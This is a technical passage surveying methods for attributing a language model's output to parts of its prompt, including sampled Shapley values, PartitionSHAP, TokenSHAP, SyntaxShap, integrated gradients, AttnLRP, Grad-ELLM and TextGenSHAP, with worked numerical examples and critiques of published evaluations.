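Thirty sentences can be ordered in about 2.7 × 10³² ways, so a direct estimate has to sample the orders. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) defines the usual estimator, which draws random orders and averages how much each unit adds when it joins the units before it. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average however few orders one draws.

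One order of the d units gives a contribution for every unit and takes d − 1 new queries, since the empty and full prompts are the same in all orders. A hundred orders of 30 sentences therefore take about 2,900 queries. The scores add up to the exact total even with a single order, so a correct sum is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

The error depends on how much a unit's contribution varies with its position. In the Nobel example, A's contribution ranges from 0 to 8, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The standard error after m orders is 3.1/√m, which is about 0.31 after 100 orders and 0.10 after 1,000. C's contribution varies less, so its standard error after 100 orders is 0.12.

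Running each order backwards as well can greatly reduce the sampling error, because each order in which A comes early is then paired with one in which it comes late. In the Nobel example, the average of A's two contributions is always 3.5 or 4, so 50 such pairs would have a standard error of 0.03. The improvement is this large because the sentences interact mostly in pairs. It would be smaller for an answer that depends on four facts together.

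*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines sampling with regression. The method fits a simple model to the sampled target scores, computes that model's Shapley values, and uses sampling to correct for the model's errors. With a linear model, it was about as accurate as Leverage SHAP, the best earlier estimator. With decision trees, it could reduce the squared error by several orders of magnitude when there were enough queries and the trees fit the target well. The tests used 10 to 640 queries per unit, which would be 400 to 25,600 queries for a 40-sentence article.

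Random generation adds a different kind of error, because the same set of sentences can get a different target score each time the model runs. *llmSHAP* (2025) stores the first output for each set and reuses it. This turns v(S) into a fixed table, so the Shapley properties hold exactly, but only for that table. A second run with fresh outputs can produce different scores.

### PartitionSHAP: groups of tokens

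For text-to-text models, the SHAP library uses PartitionSHAP rather than KernelSHAP or plain sampling. It arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups and computes Owen values, which average only over orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. With nested groups, these are also called recursive Owen values or Winter values, as SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains.

The Nobel scores depend on how one groups the sentences:

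| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 3.67 | 3.67 | −1.33 |
| A with B | 3.75 | 3.75 | −1.50 |
| B with C | 3.50 | 3.75 | −1.25 |

If A and B form a group, the four remaining orders are A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The pair's total is 7.5, which is its Shapley value when treated as a single unit. SHAP's documentation presents grouping as a way to handle correlated features, because the group's total doesn't depend on what the model does when only part of the group is present. Grouping B with C is less sensible and gives A and B different scores, although nothing in the original values distinguishes them.

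The tree saves queries because each group of tokens outside a unit's own branch is either wholly present or wholly absent. In a balanced tree of eight tokens, each token has three neighbouring groups, of one, two and four tokens. Each group can be in or out, which makes 8 sets to consider instead of 128. According to SHAP, the number of queries for a balanced tree grows quadratically with the number of tokens. That is far fewer than 2^d, but a 1,000-token prompt would still require on the order of a million queries.

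The library therefore lets the user set a maximum number of queries, which leaves some groups undivided. *ShapBPT* (2026) gives a formula for Owen values on images in which the members of an undivided group share its credit equally. So neighbouring tokens may have identical scores only because the program stopped dividing their group.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that the usefulness of Owen values depends heavily on how features are grouped, and that common ways of segmenting images produce poor groups. The same concern applies to text. A tree that follows word order puts two copies of a fact in different branches if they are a page apart, even though grouping them would be most useful in that case.

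### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) is designed for text-only access. It measures the similarity between the new and original answers as the cosine between their TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts with less weight on common words. Two answers with the same meaning but different words therefore count as dissimilar.

The method queries the model with every version of the prompt that lacks exactly one token, and with a random sample of other token subsets. A token's score is the average similarity over the prompts that contain it minus the average over those that don't. Despite the method's name, this is not the Shapley formula. Querying every subset would give the Banzhaf value, because each subset would count equally. With a small sample, the prompts that lack one token dominate the score.

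Another problem is that the algorithm as printed sets the number of queries to the smaller of two quantities, one of which is the number of tokens, so it never reaches the random sample. The researchers presumably meant the larger. With only the single removals, the Nobel sentences would score 0.5, 0.5 and −1 before normalisation. Leave-one-out gives the same ranking, and C's score is negative only because removing it matters less than removing A or B.

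Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether those words scored lower than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to assign the scores. Random scores should show no gap, but theirs had one of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

They also measured how close the sampled scores came to the scores computed from all subsets. Adding random subsets to the single removals improved the match only once the sample reached about 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, that would mean generating more than 400,000 answers. With any realistic number of samples, TokenSHAP is therefore close to leave-one-out with a similarity target, and like leave-one-out, it misses the importance of information that the prompt repeats.

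### SyntaxShap

*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) restricts which sets of words it considers instead of grouping the words. It parses the sentence into a dependency tree with the main verb at the top. An allowed set contains every word above some level of the tree, any selection of words at that level, and no words below it. A word's score is its average contribution to the allowed sets at its own level and above, with each set counted equally.

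In "Röntgen received the prize", "received" is at the top, "Röntgen" and "prize" are one level down, and "the" is below "prize". The score of "Röntgen" averages its contributions to three sets: the empty set, "received", and "received" with "prize". Ordinary Shapley values would use eight sets. But the restriction doesn't guarantee natural text, because it applies to the set before the new word joins. The model still has to process "the" on its own.

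The scores no longer add up to the total effect because the method leaves out some sets of words and weights the rest equally. Amara and colleagues instead attribute this to a language model's output not always rising as words are added, but ordinary Shapley values add up for such models too.

They tested the method on predictions of the next token after short English sentences, using GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They kept the top-scoring half of the words and measured how much probability the ten likeliest next tokens lost, so lower is better. These are the results on Generics, a dataset of general statements:

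| Method | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.572 | 0.711 |
| LIME | 0.590 | 0.689 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.257 | 0.760 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.283 | 0.786 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.350 | 0.638 |

SyntaxShap was best on Mistral, while leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values clearly beat it on GPT-2. The other two datasets show much the same pattern. Strangely, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values did worse than random scores on Mistral on all three datasets, even though keeping the words whose removal hurts most should work at least as well as keeping words at random. Until someone explains this, the Mistral ranking is weak evidence for any of the methods.

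Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". They expected the negation to have a low score, but SyntaxShap ranked it as the most important word in more than 80% of them. They conclude that the model and people reason differently. The scores could also be wrong, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Uniqueness depends on v(S)

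The theorem singles out one set of scores for a given table of target scores, but it doesn't determine how to fill in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that researchers have used so many different definitions of v(S), with such different results, that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them. The sentence about Marie Curie is a simple example. With "not" as the only unit, its Shapley value is the score with the word minus the score without it. That difference was 2.89 with deletion, 0.59 with a placeholder and 0.05 with averaging, and all three values satisfy every property in the theorem.

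Lundberg and Lee proposed defining v(S) as the model's expected output given the known parts of the input, averaged over what the missing parts could be. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this definition can credit a feature the model never uses. In one example, the output is y², and a second feature x equals 5 exactly when y does. When both equal 5, knowing either value reveals the other, so x gets half the credit, 11.25 out of 22.5. In a linear model of diabetes that did not use seven of its ten features, those seven also had non-zero scores.

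Estimating the expectation from the training data creates another problem when each feature value of an input appears nowhere else in the data. Any one value then identifies the whole input, so the first feature in every order gets all the credit, and the features' averages are equal. Most sentences in a long prompt are unique in this sense, so they would all get the same score regardless of content.

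The alternative is to fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones. A feature the model ignores then always scores zero, but the model has to process combinations that never occur in real data. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP fills in features this way in practice, even though its definition uses the conditional expectation. They cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who built classifiers that discriminate on real inputs but not on the artificial ones, so the discrimination doesn't show up in KernelSHAP's scores.

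Kumar and colleagues also show that the choice of units changes the scores even when the information is the same. Suppose the target score rises by 6 only if the prompt contains two facts. If each fact is stated in one sentence, each sentence scores 3. If a third sentence repeats the second fact, the first sentence's score rises to 4 and the other two get 1 each. The first sentence scores higher because it now completes the pair in two thirds of the orders in which the sentences can be added, instead of half.

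*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which exact Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. By a similar standard, C would be irrelevant to "Wilhelm Röntgen", since no minimal set of sentences that supports the answer includes it. Yet C lowers the answer's probability, and a user looking for text with that effect would want C to have a score. The result shows that Shapley values can conflict with this definition of relevance, which is a weaker conclusion than the title suggests.

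SHAP's defenders accept that the choice of v(S) matters. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) separates the definition of the game from the method of estimating it and sets out the assumptions behind each estimator. *Explaining by Removing* gives the strongest reply to the charge that the choice is arbitrary. If a model's output is a probability, its output for a partial input should be a probability too, and the two should obey the ordinary laws of probability. For any given distribution of inputs, the only removal rule that achieves this is to average the full model's output over the missing parts, given the known ones. Other rules approximate it or assume something false, such as that the parts of the input are independent.

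This is a good argument if the goal is to learn what information each part carries, and it is then no mistake to credit a feature that is informative but unused. The argument is less convincing for generated text, because nobody can average over all the sentences that might have filled a gap, and because the rule gives "not" a score of 0.05 even though deleting the word reverses the answer.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace each missing feature with its value in a fixed baseline input, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for this version under a longer list of axioms. The user still has to choose the baseline. When features are deleted from a language model's prompt, the natural baseline is the bare question, and the Nobel scores then account for the rise in log probability from −7 to −1. A different baseline, such as a prompt that already names Röntgen, would give different Shapley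 values that satisfy the same axioms.

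## Gradient attribution

LIME, RISE and Shapley values all require querying the model on many altered prompts. Anyone who can run the model's own code can instead compute the derivatives of the target score with respect to every prompt token at once, using about as much compute as a few queries. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, but users usually want to know what would happen if a word or sentence were missing. Most gradient-based methods try to estimate that effect from derivatives.

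### Derivatives of word vectors

Gradient attribution takes the derivative of the target score with respect to the token embeddings. It can't use the tokens themselves because a derivative requires an input that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. There is no token partway between "Röntgen" and "Curie", and a token's number in the vocabulary is an arbitrary label. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every later operation has a derivative. Backpropagation, the algorithm developers use to train networks, can therefore compute the derivative of the score with respect to every number in every embedding in one backward pass through the layers.

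Each token therefore gets a whole vector of derivatives, its gradient, which the user has to turn into one score. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested the two usual ways. The plain gradient method, often called saliency, measures the size of the gradient, either as a sum of absolute values or as a sum of squares. Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and adds the products. For a gradient g and an embedding x with d numbers each:

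saliency = |g₁| + … + |g_d|

input times gradient = g₁x₁ + … + g_d x_d

Suppose a token's embedding has only two numbers, 0.5 and −1, and the corresponding derivatives are 2 and 1. Saliency gives the token a score of 3 if we sum the absolute values of the derivatives, or 5 if we sum their squares. Input times gradient gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

Saliency measures how sensitive the target score is to a token. It is never negative, so it could not show that sentence C lowers the score of "Röntgen". Input times gradient can be negative. It is a linear estimate of how far the target score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, so it approximates the leave-one-out score under the zeroing rule. The estimate is accurate only if the target score changes at a constant rate as the embedding shrinks.

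One can score a sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. With saliency, this favours long sentences, because every token, even a comma, adds a positive score.

### Saturation

Let a and b stand for two sentences that state the same fact, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let the target score be

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

Suppose a score is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are each 1 if a particular sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is 0 without the sentences and 1 with either or both. At a = b = 1, 1 − a − b equals −1, so the maximum is 0 and stays 0 when a or b changes slightly. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and so are both input-times-gradient scores. The function has saturated, meaning that it changes at smaller values of a and b but is flat where the derivative is taken.

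Leave-one-out also gives zero here, because either sentence can replace the other. Gradients can fail even without a duplicate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2. Removing x by setting it to 0 lowers f from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out score is 1, but its gradient is zero because f is flat beyond x = 1.

Log probabilities saturate too. For a token with probability p, the derivative of the log probability is (1 − p) times the derivative of the log odds, so at p = 99.9% it is a thousandth of that derivative. Tokens the model is nearly sure of therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient of an answer's summed log probability. In the earlier split of the Nobel answer, "Wilhelm" had a log probability of −0.9 and "Röntgen" −0.1, which makes the factors 0.59 and 0.10. This saturation is a good reason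 to explain logits, or the difference between two logits, when using gradients. Arras and colleagues do so, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) does so for nearly all the methods it compares.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the derivatives over a whole path. The path is a straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there", to the actual input x. The integrated gradient of input i is

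IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the target score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In a language model, i stands for a single number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum over all its numbers.

For the two sentences with the same fact, if the baseline is a = b = 0, both inputs equal α along the path, so f = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). The derivative with respect to each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Its average is 0.5, so each sentence scores 0.5.

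The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the target score at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and it is the same requirement as local accuracy in SHAP. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change.

A program approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced points. With 20 points, the example gives 0.45 per sentence and a total of 0.90. With 200 points, the total is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5% of the right total, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total every time and adding points if it is off. A correct total shows that the integral is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible.

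"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a baseline for text in which every embedding is zero. The paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limit of unimportance, but it acknowledges that a zero vector is not a valid input. It applies this baseline to a classifier that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" scored high for numeric answers, as expected, but the name "charles" scored high for yes/no answers. Like the LIME example of "Posting", this points to a quirk of the training data.

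The path is also a choice, since any other smooth path between the same two points gives scores with the same total. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explains that methods using other paths keep the original axioms except possibly symmetry. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives sets of axioms that do uniquely identify integrated gradients. These results don't determine which baseline to use, which Arras and colleagues consider a serious practical problem. A user with a single prompt to explain has no correct explanation to tune the baseline against.

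### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline with a set of baselines. For each sample, it draws a random baseline from the set and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results over all samples. Many implementations also add a little random noise to the input.

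Suppose that half the baselines for the two-sentence example are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0). Each sentence scores 0.5 with the (0, 0) baselines, as before. Both score zero with the (1, 0) baselines, because f is already 1 at the baseline and stays 1 along the path. The average is 0.25 per sentence. The total, 0.5, is the input's score minus the mean score of the baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states this rule for random baselines in general.

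GradientSHAP averages over a set of baselines, which makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. The average is correct only in the limit of many samples, so a small sample adds noise that integrated gradients does not have. For text, the user still has to decide which embeddings to use as baselines, and a baseline that already contains a fact lowers the attribution of the sentences that state it. The method's name refers to a link with Shapley values that holds only under strong assumptions, mainly that the inputs are independent and that the model is close to linear between baseline and input.

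### From leave-one-out to Shapley values

Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values are all derivatives of a single function. Suppose each sentence in the Nobel example stays in the prompt independently with its own probability, and let E be the expected target score. E has derivatives because the probabilities, unlike the sentences, can change by small amounts. Its derivative with respect to sentence A's probability is the expected score with A minus the expected score without it.

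If B and C each stay with probability p, the four possible effects of A from the earlier table (6 alone, 0 with B, 8 with C and 1 with both) combine to

6(1 − p)² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 8p(1 − p) + p² = 6 − 4p − p²

B has the same formula. For C, the derivative is −3 + 4p − p². Different values of p give familiar scores:

| Probability of keeping each sentence | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
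| 0 | 6 | 6 | −3 | Effect when added alone |
| 1/2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | −1.25 | Banzhaf value |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Leave-one-out score |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 3.67 | 3.67 | −1.33 | Shapley value |

Guillermo Owen, after whom the Owen values are named, proved the last result in 1972. To see why it holds, suppose each sentence arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. When A arrives at time p, each of the others has already arrived with probability p, so the derivative at p is A's expected contribution on arrival. Averaging over all arrival times is the same as averaging over all orders. Integrated gradients would also compute exactly the last row for E, with a path from no sentences to all three.

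Integrated gradients on the language model itself takes a few dozen backward passes instead of thousands of masks, but it doesn't give the same numbers as integrated gradients on E. The model and E differ everywhere between the two ends of the path. Halfway along, E is an average over complete prompts in which each sentence is either fully present or absent, while the network receives one input in which every embedding has half its normal size. In the two-sentence example, f at a = b = 0.5 is 1, but the average over the four masks is 0.75.

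The final scores agree in that example only because a and b are interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ, in which the target is the smaller of x₁ and x₂ and the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole score to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number along the entire path. The Shapley values are 0.5 each because the score rises only once both inputs have changed from 0. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective. But the Shapley answer is more relevant for someone who wants to know what whole sentences contribute, because a user either includes a sentence or leaves it out.

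An embedding shrunk to half its size corresponds to no word. Many transformers begin each layer by dividing every vector by its own size, which largely undoes the shrinking until the vectors get close to zero. The path ends at a prompt full of blank positions, not at the bare question with its log probability of −7. The baseline should keep the normal embeddings of the question and the template markers if these are to stay in place.

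Integrated gradients can differ greatly from leave-one-out scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on BERT classifiers for film reviews and found average correlations of −0.05 on one dataset and 0.00 on the other. This may be partly because the study hid each token with the attention mask, whereas integrated gradients moves toward a baseline. Leave-one-out also isn't the right standard when a text repeats itself. But correlations this close to zero leave little reason to use integrated gradients as a lower-compute substitute for removing tokens.

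### AttnLRP

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) trace the unreliability of gradient explanations in transformers mainly to attention and normalization. Their remedy comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that Lundberg and Lee included in their common framework. LRP divides the target score among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and so on down to the embeddings. If a neuron's value of 10 is the sum of contributions of 6 and 4, LRP splits the neuron's share 60 to 40 between them.

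An attention layer computes each token's new vector as a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each position the token can attend to. A softmax turns products of query and key vectors into the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A position can therefore affect the new vector both through its value vector and through its effect on the weights.

Ali and colleagues treat the weights as constants and pass all the relevance through the values. This version is usually called CP-LRP. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, also follows the weights, using these rules:

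- **Linear layers** divide relevance in proportion to each input's contribution.
- **Activation functions** with one input and one output pass everything on unchanged.
- **Products**, such as an attention weight times a value, give half to each factor.
- **The softmax** uses input times gradient for that layer alone.
- **Normalization** treats the number it divides by as a constant and passes relevance straight through.

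Doubling a vector before normalization hardly changes the result, so the derivative in that direction is close to zero, and input times gradient loses nearly all the relevance in that layer. The rule for normalization prevents this loss by treating the divisor as a constant. The softmax rule does lose some relevance, because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP's scores do not add up exactly to the target. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignore the encoding of token positions.

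Splitting a product equally between its two factors agrees with Shapley values. If either factor is zero, the product is zero, so whichever factor is added second gets all the credit, and each is second half the time. But applying the rule repeatedly does not give Shapley values for the whole calculation. You et al. give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The Shapley values and the integrated gradients from zero are 8, 8 and 8 in both cases. The scores thus depend on how the factors are grouped, even though the function is the same. In two simplified attention networks that differed only in this grouping, AttnLRP's scores correlated at 0.79. Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the result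 does not show how large the error is in practice.

The evidence is mixed on which version of LRP is better. Achtibat et al. replaced the tokens of a text one by one, starting with either the most or the least important, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia with LLaMA 2-7B, a 2023 model, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. Integrated gradients scored 4.05 and input times gradient 0.18, barely better than random scores at −0.07. You et al. compared attributions with leave-one-out scores and found the reverse order. On the shorter film reviews, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP 0.22, but on the longer ones the two were almost equal.

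Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement to test explanations. They explained the logit difference between the singular and plural forms of a verb and checked whether the subject was among the two top-scoring tokens. They used only sentences where the model chose the right form.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 28% | 24% |
| Saliency | 59% | 28% |
| Input times gradient | 26% | 37% |
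| CP-LRP | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 71% | 88% |

Arras and colleagues could not explain the striking difference between the two models. A model may also have picked up whether the subject was singular or plural from another word, such as "these", in which case a faithful attribution would fail the test. Still, the plain gradient methods were close to chance on at least one model, while neither version of LRP was close to chance on either.

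LRP no longer needs specialised software for every layer. Arras and colleagues show that one can change the gradients of a few operations without changing their outputs, then compute ordinary input times gradient. For the product rule, the program writes a × b as the sum of two equal halves and treats one as a constant, which halves the gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, this method ran about 1.6 times as fast as the original AttnLRP code.

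### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce Grad-ELLM alongside new measures of faithfulness. It combines attention with gradients separately for each token the model generates. At a chosen attention layer, it takes these steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the generated token's logit with respect to each number in the attention layer's output at the last position. These derivatives, w, show which kinds of content would raise the logit.
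2. Give every earlier position i a weight λᵢ based on how well its key matches the current query.
3. Multiply the position's value vector vᵢ by both and add up the result, setting negative totals to zero:

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (w₁vᵢ₁ + … + w_d vᵢ_d))

4. Combine the scores from several layers and rescale them.

A position scores high if the model attended to it and its content pushed the logit up. Raw attention weights measure only the first condition, so they could be high for a position whose content has no effect on the answer.

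Huang and Chan replace the model's softmax weights with query-key matches rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because a softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few positions. For three positions with matches of 8, 6 and 2, the softmax weights would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, while the rescaled weights would be 1, 0.67 and 0. Rescaling spreads credit to tokens similar to the one the model attended to. This could help with repeated facts, such as A and B in the Nobel example, but it also gives credit to text that the model largely ignored.

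Grad-ELLM sets negative totals to zero, so, like ReAGent and FlashTrace, it could not mark sentence C as harmful. It also assumes that a position can be treated as the token originally there. After several layers, the vector at that position also contains information from earlier tokens, so the score for a full stop may reflect the sentence before it. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset, from 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32, but a user with a single prompt has nothing to guide that choice.

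### Sixty failures on four benchmarks

Most tests of gradient methods use short texts and correct predictions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines mistakes made by Qwen3-0.6B on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH) and programming (EvalPlus), and by Qwen3-4B on long tasks for AI agents (GAIA2), where the input averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

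For each failure, four language models proposed the first wrong token in the output, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for an alternative token that would have put the model back on a correct path. They attributed the wrong token's logit minus the alternative's, so a positive score means that a part of the input favoured the mistake. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each benchmark met all the conditions, mostly because the researchers found no suitable alternative. The results therefore apply to mistakes that depend on one token and largely exclude errors that build up over many steps.

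To compare methods, Tan and colleagues randomly sampled 60 of these cases and masked the top-scoring input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. The fix rate is the share of cases in which this succeeded. They also measured how concentrated the scores were, using the share of the total score held by the top ten content tokens and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all tokens score equally and close to 1 when one token holds the entire score.

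| Method | Fix rate | Tokens masked, average | Share in top ten | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 100% | 1.7 | 52% | 0.73 |
| CP-LRP | 100% | 2.0 | 51% | 0.71 |
| Plain gradient | 96.7% | 3.7 | 44% | 0.68 |

The fix rates hardly distinguish the methods, since 96.7% is 58 cases out of 60 and masking enough of any prompt will change the next token. The number of tokens masked is more informative, and plain gradients needed about twice as many. The study included no random ranking for comparison, and a "fix" means only that the model dropped the wrong token, whether or not it chose the right one. Concentrated scores are easier to read but can fall on the wrong words. Tan and colleagues consider the two versions of LRP comparable for this purpose.

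In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Plain gradients gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP methods gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas", the words that state the rule. The word "commas" clearly counted against writing a comma in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. A method without negative scores would not show this difference.

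The researchers judged that input scores alone revealed the problem in most of the selected failures on three of the four benchmarks. Many failures on the fourth, MATH, remained unexplained even after they traced relevance through the model's layers. In one, the model was computing 1.0175²⁰ and, after writing "1.4", gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. The prompt contained all the relevant numbers and the mistake was in the arithmetic, so no ranking of input tokens would explain it. These judgements were partly subjective. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of the cases, depending on the benchmark, and reached 88% agreement on one benchmark after discussing their definitions.

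With AttnLRP, the start token and other special tokens often receive very large scores because they act as attention sinks, so Tan and colleagues leave them out when scaling the other scores. The choice of alternative token had a limited effect on which tokens ranked highest. In 12 cases where they tried three other alternatives, about 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed the same on average.

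### Cost and access

Saliency, input times gradient and AttnLRP need one forward and one backward pass for each target. The summed log probability of a 200-token answer counts as one target, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Scoring each output token separately takes 200 backward passes. Integrated gradients multiplies the number of passes by the number of points on the path. Removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each prompt token, so gradient methods save more compute as the prompt gets longer.

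Huang and Chan timed several methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds per review, and saliency and input times gradient each took 0.63. Integrated gradients with 16 points took 6.45 seconds, and ReAGent took 17.5. Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's value vectors at a time, took 45.2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend more than 16 points, so accurate integrated gradients would probably take longer.

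Memory is the main obstacle to gradient attribution on large models. A backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations, which ordinary text generation can mostly discard. Gradient checkpointing saves only some activations and recomputes the rest. According to Achtibat and colleagues, LRP with checkpointing takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Perturbation methods don't need to store activations for a backward pass, so they can still work on a machine with just enough memory to run the model.

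All of these methods need gradients, which an interface that returns only text and log probabilities does not provide. A user of a closed model could compute gradients on an open model that gives the same answer, but the scores would describe the open model.

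## Explaining outputs that depend on long documents

Suppose a prompt contains ten documents, each with 20 sentences of 25 words, and someone wants a Shapley value for every word. Each random order of the 5,000 words takes about one query per word, so 100 orders take about 500,000 queries. At one query per second, explaining a single answer would take almost six days. Most of those queries would test words in documents irrelevant to the answer.

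### Opening only some of the documents

A hierarchical method scores whole documents first and then splits only the important ones. Splitting two of the ten documents into sentences leaves 8 documents and 40 sentences, or 48 units. Splitting three of those sentences into words leaves 8 documents, 37 sentences and 75 words, or 120 units. With 100 orders in each round, the total is (10 + 48 + 120) × 100 = 17,800 queries. At ten queries per unit, the most that C-LIME uses, the total would be 1,780.

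The method may never open a document that matters. This is likely with leave-one-out scores when documents repeat one another. Shapley values handle repetition, but they need enough sampled orders when documents matter only in combination. Suppose the answer requires one fact from each of four documents, so the target score rises only when the last of the four is added. Each document is last in a quarter of all possible orders. With ten sampled orders, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the four is never last and scores zero. Even with unlimited orders, the four documents split the increase equally. If the increase is 6 points, each gets 1.5 and ranks below a document with an independent effect of 2.

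Harmful text is also easy to miss. If A, B and C from the Nobel example were in three separate documents, C's document would have the lowest score, −1.33, and anyone who opened only the highest-scoring documents would skip it. Ranking documents by the absolute value of their scores would help, but not if C were in the same document as A. That document would score 2.5 and B's would score 3.5, and neither score would suggest that the first document contains a false statement.

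### TextGenSHAP

Enouen and colleagues designed TextGenSHAP for questions about long documents. Ordinary Shapley values require a target chosen in advance, but nobody knows beforehand which answers a model will give to thousands of altered prompts. TextGenSHAP therefore treats the units as voters and the possible answers as candidates. A unit gets credit for an answer when adding the unit makes that answer more probable, and decreases count as zero. This is the Shapley–Shubik power index from game theory, which measures how often adding a voter decides an election.

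Suppose the Nobel model writes "Wilhelm Röntgen" whenever A or B is present, "Marie Curie" when given only C, and "unknown" when given no sentences. Over the six orders, A and B each turn the answer into "Wilhelm Röntgen" three times, and C turns it into "Marie Curie" twice. A, B and C therefore score 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for Röntgen, and 0, 0 and 0.33 for Curie. C's influence appears under the answer it supports instead of as a negative score for Röntgen. Like other comparisons of generated text, though, the count does not reflect changes in probability that leave the winning answer the same.

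TextGenSHAP scores passages, then sentences, then words, and opens only units whose scores exceed a threshold. It also saves time on each query. Generating an answer normally takes one pass through the decoder, the part of the model that writes the text, for every token. But altered prompts tend to produce the same few answers, so TextGenSHAP stores the answers it has seen in a tree. Answers that begin alike share a branch, so "Marie Curie" and "Marie Skłodowska Curie" split after "Marie". For each new mask, the program does the following:

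1. It runs the decoder once on the whole tree, and each token can attend only to earlier tokens on its own branch.
2. It follows the most likely token at each step and accepts the answer if the path stays inside the tree to the end.
3. Otherwise it generates the answer token by token and adds it to the tree.

The answer is the same as ordinary decoding would give. This is a form of speculative decoding, in which a program guesses several tokens and checks them together.

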